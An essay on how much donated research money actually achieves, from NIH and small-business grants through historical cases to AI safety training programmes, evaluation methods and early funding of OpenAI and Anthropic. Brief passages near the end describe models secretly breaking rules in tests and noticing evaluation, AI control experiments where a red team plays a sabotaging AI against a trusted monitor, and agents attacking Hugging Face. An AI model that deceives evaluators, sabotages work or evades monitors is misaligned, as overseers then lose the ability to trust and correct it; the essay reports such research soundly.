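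Jacob and Lefgren suggest that $1.7 million appears to buy only one paper because research funding is competitive and the losers find money elsewhere. If so, the comparison is between an NIH grant and some other grant, and only partly between money and no money, so the figure doesn't show that the NIH is a terrible investment.

Evidence from laboratories whose funding actually stopped fits this explanation. Tham (2020) studied scientists whose NIH grants lapsed temporarily because renewal was delayed. Over a two-year period around the delay, their laboratories cut spending by more than 20% in an average month and by more than 90% in the worst month. Most of the cut was in payments to employees. Scientists with other grants cut less.

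More money seems to produce more papers, but not better ones. *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, a 2022 study of NIH funding, found that as a laboratory's funding grew, its average number of citations per paper, adjusted for the field, stayed about the same. The top papers from better-funded laboratories were more successful, but their success was linked even to funding that arrived after publication, so good work probably attracts money.

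### What money does for an area of research

A donor to AI safety usually cares more about whether the field makes progress than about one scientist's publications. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to measuring a field's progress. It examines how NIH money affected patents by drug and biotechnology companies between 1980 and 2012, counting results for a whole area of research, defined as one disease studied with one scientific approach.

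Azoulay and colleagues' method relies on a quirk in the NIH's rules. Committees of scientists score applications by topic, and then each institute, which usually covers a disease or a part of the body, funds the applications assigned to it in order of score until its money runs out. Near the cutoff, which applications win is close to random. Suppose ten applications in one area fall near the cutoff. About five should succeed, but in some years seven will, and the area gets a windfall of two grants that has nothing to do with how promising it is. The researchers compared areas that received such windfalls with areas that didn't.

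An extra $10 million in NIH funding produced 2.7 more company patents, or one for every two or three grants. This is a net figure, because Azoulay and colleagues counted all the company patents related to an area, including those that didn't cite NIH research. If public money had merely replaced company research, the total would not have risen. Half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. Patents are an imperfect measure, since a few are very valuable and most are worth little, and a patent is still many steps away from improving a patient's health. Still, this is good evidence that extra money can advance a field that is already well funded.

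### What small grants do for start-ups

Extra money has the biggest effect when recipients could not have got funding elsewhere. The US Department of Energy gives grants to small companies under the Small Business Innovation Research programme. A company first applies for a Phase 1 grant, worth up to $150,000 in 2013, to test whether an idea works. Winners can then apply for a Phase 2 grant of up to $1 million.

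*Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) used data on more than 4,500 companies that applied for funding between 1995 and 2013. A typical competition had 11 applicants and one or two winners. Officials ranked the applicants without knowing how many would get money, so they couldn't adjust the ranking to make sure a favourite won.

Phase 1 winners ended up with about 19% more employees and 15% more revenue than similar companies that just missed out. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), an early draft of the research, found that a grant raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. At $150,000 per grant, that is about $1.7 million for each additional company that attracted investors. The published version, *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017), also found that the chance roughly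 doubled, and that the effects were stronger for companies short of cash. The grant seems to have helped because it let companies build and test a prototype. Howell doubts that investors were simply treating it as a sign of quality.

The effect on patents is harder to determine, because the two sources both report an increase but give very different figures. The 2019 report says that a Phase 1 grant raised a company's patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, by about 250% from an average of 12. In the 2017 article, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, report an increase of at least 30%.

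This uncertainty affects the comparison between small and large grants. On the 2019 figures, $150,000 in Phase 1 added about 30 weighted patents, while $1 million in Phase 2 added about 20, so the small grants produced roughly ten times as many per dollar. If the true Phase 1 effect were only 30%, the two would be about equal. But Phase 2 had no clear effect on employment, revenue or wages, even though Howell had to use a cruder method there that tends to overstate the grants' benefits. *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, her later overview for the National Bureau of Economic Research, adds that almost 40% of Phase 1 winners never applied for Phase 2, and that the weaker companies were more likely to apply.

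Some studies of the programme are less favourable. According to slides published by the National Academies, Wallsten (2000) compared 367 winners with 90 rejected companies and found that the grants crowded out the companies' own research spending and did not create a measurable number of jobs. His much smaller sample may explain part of the disagreement, and so may the companies that win repeatedly. In Howell's data, each earlier award reduced the effect of the next one on patents by 20%, and an older study by Josh Lerner found faster growth only among companies that hadn't won before. Cohen et al. (2026) reviewed the programme across several government agencies and listed both direct results of the energy grants and wider benefits to other companies.

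### What it costs to change someone's subject

Extra money can pay people already in a field to do more, or it can draw in people from other fields. Drawing people in is much more expensive than it sounds. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, examined competitions in which the NIH set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He compared scientists with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic. Both effects faded after four or five years.

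Myers estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change subject by looking at which grant competitions they entered. If a scientist passes up a competition with more money on an unfamiliar topic but enters one with less money close to their own work, that choice indicates how much more they would need to switch. He estimated that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to take on a project that differed by 30% from their earlier work, which is more than any of the NIH's common grants provides. In an earlier draft, quoted by Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), he estimated that a modest change would take an extra $1 million a year, four times the usual funding.

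Choosing the right people avoids much of this. Scientists responded far more to how well a topic matched their work than to how much money was on offer, according to a summary of the research, the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). Being in the 1% whose work was closest to the topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. So a donor who wants more people working on AI safety should get more for their money from researchers whose work is already close to it, or from students who haven't specialised yet. The dollar figures may also be too high for AI, since a biologist who changes subject may need new equipment and staff, while a computer scientist may need only some reading and a few months.

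The final version of the study, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), is more optimistic about targeted grants. It found that they may attract more productive scientists, which could more than make up for the extra cost. Who gets the money also matters for research funding in general. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) used a national survey of US researchers to estimate how productive each would be with more resources. It found that productivity was very uneven, and that sharing out the existing budget more efficiently could be worth billions of dollars. The exact sum deserves little weight because it comes from a model fitted to survey answers, but the result suggests that a funder's skill in choosing people can matter as much as the size of its budget.

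### How charities respond to a grant

A gift can displace other money even when no other funder is thinking about the project, because the charity may stop asking for donations. Andreoni and Payne (2011), *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, followed 8,062 American charities, most of them in social services, through their tax returns from 1985 to 2002. Simply comparing grants with donations would mislead here too, since a hurricane makes both the government and private donors give more. They therefore looked for changes in government grants that were unrelated to how much donors wanted to help.

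For every $1,000 a charity received in government grants, its private donations fell by $727. Hardly any of this came from donors who thought their taxes had already paid. In fact, a grant slightly encouraged donors, who gave $45 more. But the charity spent $137 less on fundraising, and this cost it $772 in donations. Including the saving on fundraising, the charity was $410 better off:

$1,000 + $45 − $772 + $137 = $410

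Andreoni thinks charities give up $772 in donations to save $137 on fundraising because most of them set a target for the year and stop asking once they reach it. Many managers also dislike fundraising, and watchdogs mark down charities that spend a lot on it. In a similar study of more than 13,000 Canadian charities, private giving fell by nearly the full amount of the grant. People who gave directly gave more, and the whole drop in individual giving came from events such as gala dinners.

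The result was the opposite in Britain, where Andreoni and two colleagues studied more than 5,000 applications for National Lottery grants between 2002 and 2005. Since the panels sometimes funded a charity with a slightly lower score than one they rejected, the researchers could compare similar charities before and after the decision. The grants did not fully displace other income and seem to have attracted more of it, most clearly for charities with incomes under £1 million a year. The effect lasted well beyond the year of the award. Unlike general government support, these grants usually paid for a distinct new activity, so they didn't help the charity reach a target it already had.

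These studies measure the charity's income, not what happens to the money it failed to raise. Someone who isn't invited to a fundraising gala might give to another charity or spend the money on themselves, so we know something about *q* in the formula but very little about *r*. The grants were also far larger than most private gifts, and a $100 donation is unlikely to make a charity cancel a fundraiser. Large donors have more reason to worry, but they can make a gift conditional on the charity keeping up its fundraising, much as Andreoni and Payne suggest governments could.

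### Why the results differ

Jacob and Lefgren found that $1.7 million bought one paper, while Howell found that less than a tenth of that sum changed a company's future. The results differ mainly because the recipients had different alternatives. An established medical scientist who misses out on one grant can apply for another, but a new energy company often can't raise the money elsewhere, because investors struggle to judge its technology and it has no collateral for a bank loan.

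Comparing winners with losers can also understate how much grants add to a field. Suppose ten scientists apply to an agency that funds five of them, and a foundation then funds three of the other five. Each funded project produces five papers, and the unfunded scientists produce none. The agency's winners average five papers and its losers average three, so a grant seems to add two. But if the agency pays for a sixth scientist, the foundation still funds three of the remaining four, so nine projects go ahead instead of eight and the field gains five papers. Losing applicants in the NIH study also found other money, so the grants probably increased the output of medical research by more than they increased the recipients' own output.

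When a field is short of people, comparing laboratories that won grants with those that lost can instead overstate how much the money adds to the field. If a winning laboratory uses its grant to hire a researcher away from a losing one, the gap between them grows, but the field has the same number of researchers as before. Something similar can happen on a large scale when money grows faster than the supply of trained people. The US Congress doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003 and then slowed its growth, which left many young scientists competing for grants whose number had stopped growing.

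AI safety has both kinds of recipient. A newcomer with no other backer resembles one of Howell's young companies, and even a small grant may determine whether the work happens. An established organisation with several large funders is more like the medical scientist with other grants to apply for. Giving to it still helps the field, as long as those funders have other work worth funding.

### Dimes for a polio vaccine

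These studies all measure the average result of many grants, but donors may also hope to pay for something that changes the world. Polio is the best-known case in which many small gifts did that. In 1938 President Franklin Roosevelt, who had lost the use of his legs to polio, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis. The entertainer Eddie Cantor asked radio listeners to post their dimes to the White House, and more than 2.6 million arrived. The campaign was called the March of Dimes, and the foundation later took that name.

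Much of the money went on care for patients. The rest paid for research, including the work that established there were three types of poliovirus, and Jonas Salk's vaccine made from killed virus. In 1954 the foundation paid for a trial of Salk's vaccine that involved about 1.8 million children and more than 200,000 volunteers. In the areas where researchers gave some children a dummy injection, about 200,000 children got the vaccine and about the same number got the dummy. Polio paralysed 33 of the children who got the vaccine and 115 of those who got the dummy. The government licensed the vaccine in April 1955, on the day the results came out.

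Salk had rivals who were working on live vaccines. Hilary Koprowski, who worked for the drug company Lederle, had given one to 20 children in 1950. Albert Sabin was developing another, which researchers tested on millions of people in the Soviet Union in 1959 and which the United States began to license in 1961. The six years between Salk's licence and Sabin's are only a rough estimate of the time that the donors saved. Without Salk's vaccine, American officials would have been in more of a hurry to test the live ones, so backing Salk may have saved less than six years. But the foundation was also paying for Sabin's research, so if it had never existed, both men would have needed another funder.

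The government was spending little on polio research, perhaps partly because the foundation was spending so much, so it might have stepped in if the foundation hadn't. Nobody can now measure how large this displacement was. Even a short delay in vaccination would have left many more people paralysed, since polio paralysed about 16,000 Americans a year in the early 1950s. If the foundation's money brought vaccination forward by three years, and vaccination prevented half of the cases in that time, about 24,000 people escaped paralysis in the United States alone.

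The speed also led to harm. Within weeks of the licence, Cutter Laboratories sold batches that still contained live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. Earlier, in the 1930s, money from charity balls for Roosevelt's birthday had helped to pay for Maurice Brodie's polio vaccine, which researchers tested on thousands of children and then abandoned. Charitable research looks less risky than it is because the donors who paid for Salk's vaccine are much better remembered than those who paid for Brodie's.

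### One donor and the contraceptive pill

Katharine McCormick's support for the pill is a clearer case, because hardly anyone else was willing to pay. She had a degree in biology and a fortune from her late husband's family. In 1953 the birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger took her to meet Gregory Pincus, a biologist who thought hormones could stop women from ovulating. The drug company Searle had declined to fund the idea, and the Planned Parenthood Federation had given him only small grants. McCormick paid for nearly all the work that followed, about $2 million in total.

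In 1951 chemists at Syntex, a company in Mexico City, made a hormone that worked when swallowed, and a chemist at its rival Searle soon made a similar one. But neither company was trying to produce a contraceptive. Many American states restricted birth control, companies feared a Catholic boycott, and the US government avoided the subject. Syntex's American partner, Parke-Davis, refused to sell the hormone as a contraceptive. With so few other possible funders, *q* must have been low. If it was 0.1, McCormick's gift achieved at least 90% of its face value whatever *r* was.

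Searle supplied the hormone for Pincus's tests, and in 1960 the US government approved the company's pill, Enovid, as a contraceptive. A West German company began selling another pill in 1961, and Syntex's hormone reached American women as a contraceptive in 1962. McCormick's money had paid for the evidence that a pill worked, and the other companies could learn from it before they took the risk themselves, so the gap of a year or two may understate how much time she saved. Without her, somebody would probably have combined the same ingredients eventually, but plausibly several years later.

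Developing the pill this quickly harmed women who tested it. In the main trials, which began in Puerto Rico in 1956, researchers gave them far higher doses than modern pills contain, told them little about the risks and dismissed many of their complaints about side effects.

McCormick's support mattered most before companies could see that the pill would sell. In 1957 the government approved Enovid for menstrual disorders, with a warning that it prevented ovulation. By late 1959 about half a million American women were taking it, many of them presumably to prevent pregnancy. After that, drug companies had a commercial reason to pay for better pills.

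## What have donations to AI safety achieved?

Katharine McCormick could tell what her money had bought, because there was a pill and women were taking it. Most donors to AI safety want to make a catastrophe less likely, and nobody can count the catastrophes that didn't happen. They can only follow the money along the steps that should lead to a lower risk:

1. A donor gives money, and a funder or charity turns it into grants.
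2. The grants pay for researchers, training places or organisations.
3. The researchers or organisations produce a finding, a method or a rule.
4. Companies or governments act on it, and the risk falls.

Funders' lists of grants cover the first step, but the lists are incomplete. Manifund found that Coefficient Giving's public database leaves out a $160 million grant announced in July 2026. Training programmes survey their former participants about the second step. We can trace the third step for a few organisations and methods.

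Nobody has measured whether donations to AI safety have made AI safer. Evaluators instead count papers, jobs and new organisations, which can mislead. Ryan Kidd, who helps run the research fellowship MATS, made this point in a discussion of *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a 2026 audit by the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters. He noted that people in the field still disagree about whether one of its best-known techniques, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, is good or bad for safety. A programme whose alumni had written a hundred papers on that technique would look very productive but might have increased the risk.

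### What became of the people MATS trained

MATS pairs people fairly new to AI safety research with experienced mentors for a few months and pays them a stipend. It has published more about its results than most such programmes. In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021 and summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49% were employed or interning in alignment or the related field of AI control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. About two-thirds had published alignment research, most often as a post on the web forum LessWrong.

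Those 72 respondents were 46% of the roughly 157 alumni, and 56 of them reported doing alignment work. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the other 85 were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were. People with a good job in the field are probably more willing to answer a survey about it, so the true share is likely somewhat below the 78% found among respondents.

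Later results look similar. MATS reports that 61% of the 36 scholars who stayed on for an extension in 2024 were working full-time on AI safety within five months. Most of the 123 alumni who answered another survey in 2025 worked at AI safety organisations. MATS treats these answers as an upper bound on its impact, because alumni who are doing well are more likely to respond.

None of this shows that MATS caused their success. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated would probably have found another way into the field. MATS also asked the scholars of winter 2023–24 what they might have done otherwise, and let them give several answers. Doing alignment research without a mentor was mentioned by 24%, and working for a technology company on something else by 21%.

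In the 2024 alumni survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure is hard to use because it combines the two answers, so someone who saw a 20% chance of this counts as much as someone who was nearly sure.

Kidd says the main aim of MATS is to get talented people into AI safety work as fast as possible, even if they would have got there eventually. 10% of alumni said MATS brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Six months is a small part of a thirty-year career, but a sixth of the time left if dangerous AI is three years away. A programme that mainly speeds people up is therefore worth much more to a donor who expects dangerous AI soon.

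In the 2025 survey, 32 people said MATS had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their CV, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do. A better CV or reference may only help one applicant get a job ahead of another, though it can also save employers time in finding good people.

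### Adding a researcher or moving one

According to Thomas-Walters, a training programme enlarges the field only if its participants would not have entered the field otherwise and nobody equally good would have filled their jobs. She checked what 17 programmes, including MATS and BlueDot Impact, publish about their results. None had compared its participants with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims.

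Suppose a programme costs $1 million and 20 of its participants go on to work in AI safety. That looks like $50,000 per researcher. But if 15 of them would have entered the field anyway, the programme added five, at $200,000 each. If somebody equally good would have done the work in two of those five cases, it added only three, at about $333,000 each. In general:

cost per added researcher = total cost / (*n* × *a* × *b*)

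Here *n* is the number of participants who enter the field, *a* is the share of them who would not have entered otherwise, and *b* is the share of those whose work no one equally good would have done in their place. Programmes often publish *n* or something close to it, but they rarely publish the full cost and know very little about *a* and *b*.

AI Safety Camp, which organises newcomers into research teams, commissioned an outside assessment from the consultancy Arb Research. The camp has run on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, so it would look cheap if it produced even a few new researchers a year. But Arb warned that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, and that some who seemed to move into research through the camp may not have needed its help. Thomas-Walters found no other programme among the 17 that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in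 full, and she noticed that richer programmes tended to share less. Kidd replied that the camp had more reason to commission an assessment because it had struggled to raise money.

*b* seems to be low for junior researchers. Thomas-Walters cites a review by Weronika Żurek, who estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. By one count, 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, so unless the field grows extremely fast, many of these fellows will be competing for the same jobs. Żurek thinks the field is instead short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers.

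Two programmes may also count the same person as a success. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay looked up more than 600 participants and alumni of nine fellowships and found that over 10% of fellows went on to do another fellowship.

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, asked people who were already doing promising work on long-term risks what had brought them into it. Their answers can show which courses, books and friends they remember as important. But the surveys leave out everyone who took the same courses and then did something else, so a donor can't use them to work out how often a course leads people into this work.

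Hardly anyone has studied whether employers would have found someone else. Thomas-Walters found only one organisation that came close to studying this, the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The charity reported 15 cases in which it suggested a candidate whom the employer wasn't otherwise considering, and the employer hired them.

### Estimates of research that hasn't happened yet

When nobody has measured a programme's effect, evaluators sometimes model it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, estimated how many extra years of technical safety research several student programmes would produce. It adjusted these years for the quality of the research and for what the students would have done anyway:

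| Programme | Cost | Extra research years | Extra research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, which taught rationality and some AI safety | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Machine-learning safety course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |

By these estimates, a dollar spent on stipends achieves about 70 times as much as a dollar spent on the Atlas Fellowship. Part of the gap exists because the model counts only the fellowship's contribution to technical safety research.

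The same method produces more startling results for professionals. It estimates that a $5,200 social event at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, yields 150 extra research years, or one for every $35. That is hard to reconcile with Myers's estimate that it takes $1 million a year to get a medical scientist to change subject modestly. Computer scientists may cost less to move, but a difference of tens of thousands of times would be surprising. The Center meant its models to support decisions, not determine them. They are most useful for showing which assumptions matter, and someone still has to check those assumptions against what participants actually do.

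Coefficient Giving faced a similar problem when it looked back in 2026 on a round of grants to programmes that steer people into high-impact careers, in AI safety and elsewhere. It forecast that each dollar would create about $5,500 of social benefit, but warned that such numbers were early and uncertain. It also found that applicants tracked their outcomes in very different ways. If the estimate were a hundred times too high, a dollar would still create $55 of benefit, so such an error would hardly affect whether to fund these programmes, though it could easily affect which of them to fund.

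### What funders publish about their own grants

Other funders have published less about how their grants turned out. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund gave examples of grants it would make only if it had more money. These examples helped donors see what more donations would probably fund, but they didn't cover the results of past grants. According to Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund's last written report on its grants covers the period up to March 2024. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has promised a first quarterly report before the end of 2026.

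Some organisations report whatever is easiest to count. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations, reports 30 launches, 200 career transitions and $500 million in later funding. BlueDot says that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but Thomas-Walters could find no definition of such a role. Later funding is some evidence of quality, because it means other people were impressed. But it is weaker evidence than it looks if funders rely on each other's judgement, since one funder's early mistake could then lead others to give a lot of money.

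Coefficient Giving probably knows more than it publishes. Kidd says it has carried out several detailed investigations of MATS and never released them. He suspects they are better than most outsiders could manage, because judging safety research takes specialists who are hard to hire. Another commenter objected that independent evaluations are normally more trustworthy, and that choosing between grants is a different job from measuring their effects. Either way, small donors can't check the funder's reasoning if it isn't published.

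Public criticism seems to help. After Thomas-Walters published her audit, ML4Good, which runs AI safety courses, released an assessment previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes the survey's response rate and the full cost per outcome. It has no comparison group, but ML4Good aims to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

### Three results that began with donated money

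Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, grew out of MATS, a donor-funded programme. Apollo co-founder Marius Hobbhahn, a former MATS scholar, told MATS that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist" without the programme. He explains that founders need to know and trust each other, and that MATS let them find out how the others worked.

Hobbhahn is well placed to judge this, but his claim is about the organisation, not its findings. Anthropic has also published research on deceptive models, and in 2023, the year Apollo began, the British government set up an institute to test advanced AI. Without Apollo, others would probably have made many of the same discoveries, but its independence from the companies whose models it tests is harder to replace.

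In 2025 Apollo worked with OpenAI on training that made models much less likely to secretly break rules during tests. However, the models also became more likely to notice they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement. Here a donation led to a company's experiment, but it is unclear how much safer the models became in ordinary use.

Another founder, Jesse Hoogland, gives MATS less credit. His organisation, Timaeus, studies how AI systems develop during training. He thought something like Timaeus's research would probably have existed anyway, but estimated that MATS brought it forward by more than a year.

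Redwood Research developed a research method called AI control. Much alignment research aims to make AI systems trustworthy, while control researchers look for precautions that would prevent serious harm even if a system is not. In a typical experiment, one team plays an untrustworthy AI and tries to sabotage a task. Another team designs safeguards, such as having a weaker but trusted model check the work and pass the most suspicious parts to a person.

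Open Philanthropy gave Redwood about $25 million between 2021 and 2023. The Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave another $6.6 million in 2022 before the exchange collapsed. This money paid for other research as well as the method.

AI companies might well have developed control methods without Redwood, because they have a strong interest in stopping their own agents from doing damage. Banks and intelligence agencies have long had to guard against dishonest employees, so the basic idea was available. The US government now also pays universities to study control. The donations probably mattered mostly for timing, since Redwood had a research programme on control by 2023, before companies were giving agents much unsupervised work. But OpenAI's agents still attacked Hugging Face in 2026, so inventing control methods early is not enough if companies don't apply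 them well.

The third example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a law adopted in September 2025 that requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Encode, an advocacy group that depends on donations, co-sponsored the bill. A year earlier, Encode and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety had co-sponsored a stricter bill, but the governor vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice.

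The case that donations made a large difference is weaker here. The leading companies were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, and the European Union drew up similar requirements in 2025. California might have passed some law of this kind without the campaign. The donors may still have helped it pass sooner, and a legal duty is harder for companies to drop than a voluntary promise. Anthropic, for example, weakened its pledge to pause. It is too early to say whether the law has prevented any accidents.

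All three examples are successes, and it is easy to trace a success back to a donation after the fact. An estimate of what a typical grant achieves must also include the grants that led to nothing.

### Following the applicants who just missed out

A fairer test would start with everyone who applied. Economists have compared medical scientists just above and just below the funding line, and Thomas-Walters proposes doing the same for AI safety training. The method would also work for grants:

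1. Take the scores that reviewers gave past applicants and find the cut-off.
2. Before looking at any results, write down what counts as success, such as working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision.
3. Look up both groups on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, ideally without knowing who was accepted.
4. Compare the people close to the cut-off.

With enough applicants, researchers can fit a line to the results on each side of the cut-off:

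*Y* = α + τ*D* + β*S* + γ*DS*

*Y* is the outcome, *S* is the applicant's score minus the cut-off, and *D* is 1 for people who were accepted and 0 for the rest. The β and γ terms account for stronger applicants doing better anyway. The jump at the cut-off, τ, is the programme's effect on a borderline applicant.

This only works if people just above and just below the line are about equally good. In AI safety they probably are, because selection is so uncertain. MATS (2026) analysed its own admissions and found that application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test helped predict who got in but not how well they did. Thomas-Walters also mentions a senior researcher who reassessed 60 junior ones. The changes in ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale, and one of the two strongest performers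 had at first seemed below average. The MATS ratings cover only people who got in, so they don't imply that applicants far below the line were just as good.

The groups to compare already exist. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list. At grantmaking.ai, the 33 winners could be compared with the roughly 58 projects that reviewers endorsed but the money didn't cover. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by 1 November 2026, so it may have the largest set if it kept its records of rejected applicants.

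Small numbers are the main difficulty. If about half of the people in each group succeed, then a simple comparison could reliably detect only differences of roughly this size:

| Comparison | Smallest difference it would reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 33 funded and 58 unfunded applicants, as at grantmaking.ai | 30 percentage points |
| 63 people on each side of the line, as at MATS | 25 percentage points |
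| 400 people on each side | 10 percentage points |

"Reliably" here means an 80% chance of finding a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. Fitting the sloping lines takes even more people. If a grant raised someone's chance of staying in the field from 50% to 65%, an impressive result, an analysis of grantmaking.ai's data would probably not detect it. Finding no effect would therefore not prove that there was none.

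Thomas-Walters suggests pooling several programmes, which would help show whether they work in general but not which works best. BlueDot alone might reach 400 people in each group. But its grants range from $100 to $200,000, and averaging the effects of travel money and a year's salary would reveal little about either.

Rejected applicants may also find money elsewhere, as medical scientists do, which would hide part of the effect. For example, Lightcone Commons, a new funder, imports applications from grantmaking.ai. Anyone running the test would have to record who got funded later. They would also need the applicants' consent or another legal basis, since people submitted their details for a selection decision, not research.

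A commenter who has worked with ML4Good raised a different objection. They said the best three participants in a 15-place course often matter more than the other 12 combined, but the test compares only the 15th applicant with the 16th. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without the course. That seems plausible, although a good mentor might make the most difference to the best students. The test is therefore more useful for deciding whether to pay for a few more places than whether a programme should exist.

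A lottery among equally promising applicants would give more reliable evidence. Kidd objects that MATS's mentors are volunteers who want to choose whom they work with. He adds that the results would take 6 to 18 months and that the field is short of time. Neither objection applies to looking up past applicants, and MATS already has application data from five cohorts.

Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for AI safety grants or training. The closest example Thomas-Walters found is a 2024 study by Fodor and Tidmarsh of conferences in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. They compared how attendees and other people changed over time but didn't use the conferences' admission decisions.

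The comparison would help estimate *a* but not *b*. Suppose 60% of the people just above the line end up in AI safety jobs, compared with 45% of those just below. If the number of jobs is fixed, the programme may only have changed who got them. To find out, Thomas-Walters suggests asking employers, each time they hire, who else was on the final list and what the employer would have done if the successful candidate had not applied.

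## Have gifts meant for safety sped up AI instead?

If a training programme only changes who gets a job, its donors have wasted their money but done no harm. Some other gifts may have done harm by speeding up AI. People who feared advanced AI put money into two of the companies that now lead the race to build it, and researchers working on safety developed a method that helped turn language models into a popular product. Anything that speeds up AI leaves less time to make it safe, so a gift can do more harm than good even if it also pays for useful safety research.

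### OpenAI's start as a charity

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its founders, who included Sam Altman and Elon Musk, wanted it to work without having to earn a return for investors, and they announced that its backers had committed $1 billion. In March 2024, after Musk sued the company, OpenAI said the nonprofit had raised only about $135 million, including less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

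More than a fifth of that came from Open Philanthropy, which promised $10 million a year for three years. Its *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains why. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership instead. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy knew that most of OpenAI's work was advancing AI, but expected the main benefit to come from the partnership. If AI transformed the world within 20 years, it reasoned, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the result than groups that only studied the risks.

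OpenAI soon needed more money than donors were giving. Musk left the board in early 2018, and OpenAI said it was looking for more funders to pay for staff and computing power. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. In 2023 the board dismissed Altman, but staff and investors revolted and he was back within days. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee who had voted to dismiss him, lost her seat. Directors who cared about safety could not control the company even by using their strongest power, which was to dismiss its chief executive.

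In the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one commenter, who had reread messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky, saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. The commenter thought that, most likely, either OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit arm before 2019, or its first backers would have given more. If the for-profit arm would have come sooner, the grant delayed OpenAI's turn to business, which is the opposite of what critics fear.

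Another commenter thought $30 million could have mattered because research is so unpredictable. They compared it to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. With *n* million dollars, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^*n*

Without the grant, OpenAI would have had about $105 million in donations and a 65% chance of success, which the grant raised to 74%. But if OpenAI could have drawn on the full $1 billion, it would almost certainly have succeeded anyway, and the grant added practically nothing. The grant's effect depends on whether the other backers would have given more if asked, which nobody knows.

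A former board member of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, rejected the comparison. In their experience, investors funded laboratories that had a good story and smaller signs of progress, so OpenAI could have replaced the $30 million without a breakthrough. This seems right for a laboratory with such well-known researchers. The $30 million is therefore unlikely to have had a large effect on OpenAI's budget, though going without it might have caused a delay of some months.

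OpenAI may have gained more from Open Philanthropy's approval than from its money. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, most obviously approval. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, so people worried about AI could see that a leading safety funder backed OpenAI. That could have helped OpenAI recruit them. Nobody has measured this effect, but Open Philanthropy can hardly dismiss it, since it hoped its own involvement would make safety work more respectable.

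### Anthropic's early investors

In 2021 Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. They argued that researchers need nearly state-of-the-art models to study the dangers of the most advanced ones, but that the company shouldn't race ahead of its competitors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, led its first investment round, which raised $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz took part on Karnofsky's advice, and so did the charity now called Macroscopic. About a year later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested $500 million in non-voting shares.

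In Forbes India's *Change agents*, Moskovitz's wife, Cari Tuna, says the couple backed both companies "before it was obvious that these labs would make money". WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic's shares have since begun trading at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

Tallinn's policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He thinks Anthropic's founders could have raised as much money elsewhere, perhaps on better terms, but didn't want venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape their early strategy. He also expects his investments to be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work will need the money most.

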